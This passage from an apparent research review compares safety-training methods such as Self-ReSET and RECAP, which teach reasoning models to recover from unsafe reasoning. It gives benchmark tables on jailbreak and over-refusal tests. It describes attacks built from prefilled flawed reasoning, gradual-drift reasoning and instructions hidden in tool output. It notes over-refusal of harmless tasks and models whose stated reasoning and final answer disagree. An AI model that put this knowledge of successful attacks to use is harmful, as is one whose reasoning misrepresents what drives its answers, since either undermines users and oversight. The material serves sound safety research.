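1. The model reasons about a request, and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks the reasoning for harm, again requiring two flagged tokens in a row.
2. Software cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores it with the request. The store holds 256 openings and discards the oldest first.
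3. Later attempts start from stored openings whenever there are any, and otherwise from an ordinary request.
4. The model earns 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a safe answer that doesn't refuse a harmless one, and 0 for anything else.

When an attempt that began from a stored opening fails, the failure isn't added to the store, which keeps errors from building on one another. The training set had 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests.

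The researchers compared this method with ordinary reward training and with their own reproduction of RECAP, whose code was not yet public.

| Model and test | Original model | Ordinary reward training | RECAP, reproduced | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |
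| Distilled Qwen 7B, XSTest | 91.2% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, XSTest | 96.4% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, XSTest | 98.8% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

*Share of safe answers on WildJailbreak and of harmless requests answered on XSTest.*

The three methods again differed very little on plain harmful requests, and all scored at least 95.6 percent on one standard set. Self-ReSET caused little or no over-refusal, and average scores on two years of the AIME mathematics competition changed by between −0.8 and +2.7 points. In a test that varied the amount of training data, Self-ReSET needed fewer requests than ordinary reward training to become equally safe.

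The method can store only the mistakes that the guard model, Qwen3Guard, detects. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o label 2,935 partial pieces of reasoning. By those labels, 94.2 percent of the pieces Qwen3Guard flagged were unsafe, but it missed 904 unsafe pieces, about 35 percent of all the unsafe ones. Models trained this way may therefore get little practice with the kinds of harm that are hardest to notice.

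### Whether a model's own mistakes teach more

There is good reason to expect a model to learn recovery better from its own flawed reasoning than from another model's, because in ordinary use it has to recover from its own. Another model's reasoning may contain mistakes it would never make and leave out ones it often makes. The model's mistakes also change during training, so a collection of them becomes outdated unless it is constantly refreshed.

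Self-ReSET beat the reproduced RECAP on all four sets of disguised requests, for all three models. The reproduction took its supplied openings for harmful requests from the original distilled Qwen 7B, so both methods trained that model on its own mistakes on those requests. Self-ReSET still led by 16.4 points on WildJailbreak. For the Llama model, RECAP's openings came from a different model, but the lead was only 1.6 points. The gap should have been larger for Llama if the source of the mistakes mattered most.

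Other differences could explain Self-ReSET's lead. Its openings were recent, ended where the harm began and had priority over ordinary requests. The reproduction of RECAP also used a pass-or-fail reward, although Peng and colleagues had found that a graded safety score raised their Llama model's WildJailbreak result from 82.2 to 88.8 percent. However, the reproduction trained for six passes through the data, compared with three for Self-ReSET.

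Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with openings from two different model families and got almost equal WildJailbreak scores, 90.7 and 89.9 percent. The comparisons show that Self-ReSET works well as a whole, but they don't isolate the value of training on a model's own mistakes. That would require an experiment that varied only the source of the openings, keeping their age, length and share of the training the same.

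### Fewer unsafe starts

*Self-ReSET* claims that training for recovery also makes a model less likely to begin reasoning unsafely. Suppose a share u of harmful requests leads to unsafe reasoning, and the model recovers in a share r of those cases. If safe reasoning always led to a safe answer, the share of harmful answers would be

$$u\,(1-r)$$

The trained Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 8.7 percent of the WildJailbreak requests. This figure alone doesn't show how often the model recovered from unsafe reasoning. It would be the same if the reasoning became unsafe on 58 percent of requests and the model recovered in 85 percent of those cases, or if the reasoning became unsafe on only 10 percent and the model recovered in 13 percent of those.

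The researchers measured r, which was substantially higher after Self-ReSET than after the other reward-based methods. As evidence for a lower u, they offer one pair of examples. The original Llama model plans harmful text from the start, while the trained one considers the ethics of the same request and refuses without any unsafe reasoning. The pair illustrates the claim but can't show how often this happens. It also compares the trained model with the untrained one, so ordinary reward training might have had the same effect. A direct test would count how often the guard model flags each trained model's reasoning on the same requests.

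### Repeated interference and unfamiliar requests

A model might learn to recover from flawed reasoning only the first time it is inserted. To test this, Peng and colleagues supplied flawed reasoning, let the model respond, and then told it to start over from the same flawed reasoning. After three rounds, the RECAP-trained Llama still answered safely 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.7 percent after ordinary reward training.

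In the test with flawed openings, the model began questioning its reasoning in the first quarter of its own text in only 31.1 percent of cases, and in the last quarter in 12.0 percent, which suggests that it wasn't just reacting to the point where the supplied text ended. It also questioned its reasoning more often on WildJailbreak, where it was given no reasoning to continue (74.2 percent of requests, against 43.9 percent after ordinary reward training). These counts don't show that the questioning caused the refusals, since many apparent switches in a model's reasoning have no measurable effect on the outcome.

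The RECAP-trained Llama had more trouble with disguises that were absent from training. Across five tests of such disguises, it gave safe answers 78.9 to 88.1 percent of the time, compared with 51.9 to 71.0 percent for ordinary reward training. Even on its best test, about 12 percent of its answers were harmful.

*Self-ReSET* tested how often models recovered after different amounts of unsafe reasoning that they had written themselves. The distilled Qwen 7B recovered 74.8 percent of the time after 50 tokens, but only 39.7 percent after a complete piece of reasoning. Qwen3-8B's recovery rate fell much less, from 87.7 to 81.1 percent. These tests closely resemble the method's training, so the method probably performs better on them than it would on other tests.

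The hardest test of Self-ReSET used reasoning that moves gradually towards harm and seems harmless at each stage. Most of these attacks still succeeded against the two distilled models trained with Self-ReSET, which gave safe answers 23.5 and 37.0 percent of the time. With the reproduced RECAP, the rates were much lower, at 2.0 and 10.5 percent.

Models may have similar trouble when they must infer a harmful aim. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of harmful requests through long texts. Two safety-trained versions of the distilled Qwen 7B gave no unsafe responses when the request was explicit. When they had to piece the request together, one gave unsafe responses 18 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. Neither version had RECAP or Self-ReSET training, so these results don't show whether recovery training would help.

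Some models can recover without extra training if software prompts them at the right moment. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, scored the reasoning as a model wrote it and inserted a short safety reminder when the score fell too low. Adding the reminder within the first one to three steps was usually enough. In one model that handles both images and text, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 63.3 to 5.7 percent. This suggests that recovery training partly teaches a model when to use an ability it already has.

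### What a reward for the final answer leaves unchecked

Peng and colleagues also replaced a model's entire reasoning with flawed text and made it answer immediately. The RECAP-trained Llama still answered safely 98.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.3 percent after ordinary reward training. It could not correct the reasoning, so it must have switched to a safe response during the transition to the answer or in the answer itself, the opposite of the refusal cliff. This is good for the user, but it means the written reasoning had little control over the outcome.

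Attempt 4 in the invented episode shows how an answer-only reward allows this. The attempt receives the full reward, so training reinforces its harmful reasoning along with its refusal.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* measured how often reasoning and answer differ in safety. For a small Gemma 4 model given plain harmful requests, they differed in 5.8 percent of cases normally and 37.4 percent with a flawed opening, even though 97.4 percent of the answers after such openings were safe. The paper calls this mismatch deceptive, but it is not evidence that the model meant to deceive. The paper's remedy keeps RECAP's flawed openings and also rewards reasoning that recognises the harm and turns away from it.

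Other methods score the reasoning differently. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) scores the answer and the reasoning separately, so attempt 4 would earn 0.6 for its refusal and −0.4 for its reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives half a point for reasoning that identifies all the key risks and half a point for reasoning that contains nothing harmful. *ACTR* (2026) rewards agreement between reasoning and answer, so attempt 2 would earn the full reward for agreement even though its reasoning and answer are both harmful.

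These rewards all depend only on what the model writes. A model could learn to write safer reasoning while something else continued to determine its answer. To test for this, researchers would have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Giving agents an explicit way to refuse

With an agent, a safe final message is even weaker evidence, because the agent may have made a forbidden tool call before refusing. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases most of the reward on the whole run. At each step, the agent writes a plan and, if it chooses, a separate safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer or calls a refusal tool that ends the run. Calling the refusal tool prevents the agent from refusing and then carrying on, but the agent may already have done harm.

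The agent attempts each training task four times. A language model compares every pair of runs, including their reasoning and tool calls, and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Each win earns 1 point and each tie 0.5, so a run can earn up to 3. The reward also includes points for correct formatting and a penalty for long turns. The table shows results on AgentHarm, which was not used in training.

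| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% |

*Before and after training; harm scores run from 0 to 1.*

Only Qwen2.5-7B became clearly less harmful, and its harm scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 across six repeats of its training. Phi-4 became much more willing to do harmless tasks but somewhat less safe. Without the separate safety check, Qwen2.5-7B refused 59 percent of harmful tasks, fewer than in any of the repeats, but its harm score of 0.12 was within their range. The check therefore had a clearer effect on refusals than on harm.

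Most of these refusals probably came early. After training, the runs that Qwen2.5-7B didn't refuse had an average harm score of 0.52. Its overall average was 0.09, so the refused runs must have averaged about 0.03. The comparisons also favour early refusals, because the judging model is instructed that an agent should refuse a harmful task straight away.

Attacks hidden in a tool's output better test whether an agent can stop partway, because the danger appears only after the agent has started. Refusals of such attacks rose from 44 to 61 percent in Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 68 to 54 percent in Phi-4. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that an agent's next action may not follow from its written safety check.

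Agents can also learn from their own failures. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) showed a model its failed runs and had it propose corrected ones. Automatic checks removed proposals that were unsafe or invalid or that contained needless refusals, and the model trained on the best of the rest. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compliance with harmful AgentHarm tasks fell from 71.9 to 12.5 percent, and unnecessary refusals in a separate test fell from 10.4 to 8.2 percent. However, the corrected runs start from the beginning of the task, so the model may have learned to avoid mistakes but not to stop after making one.
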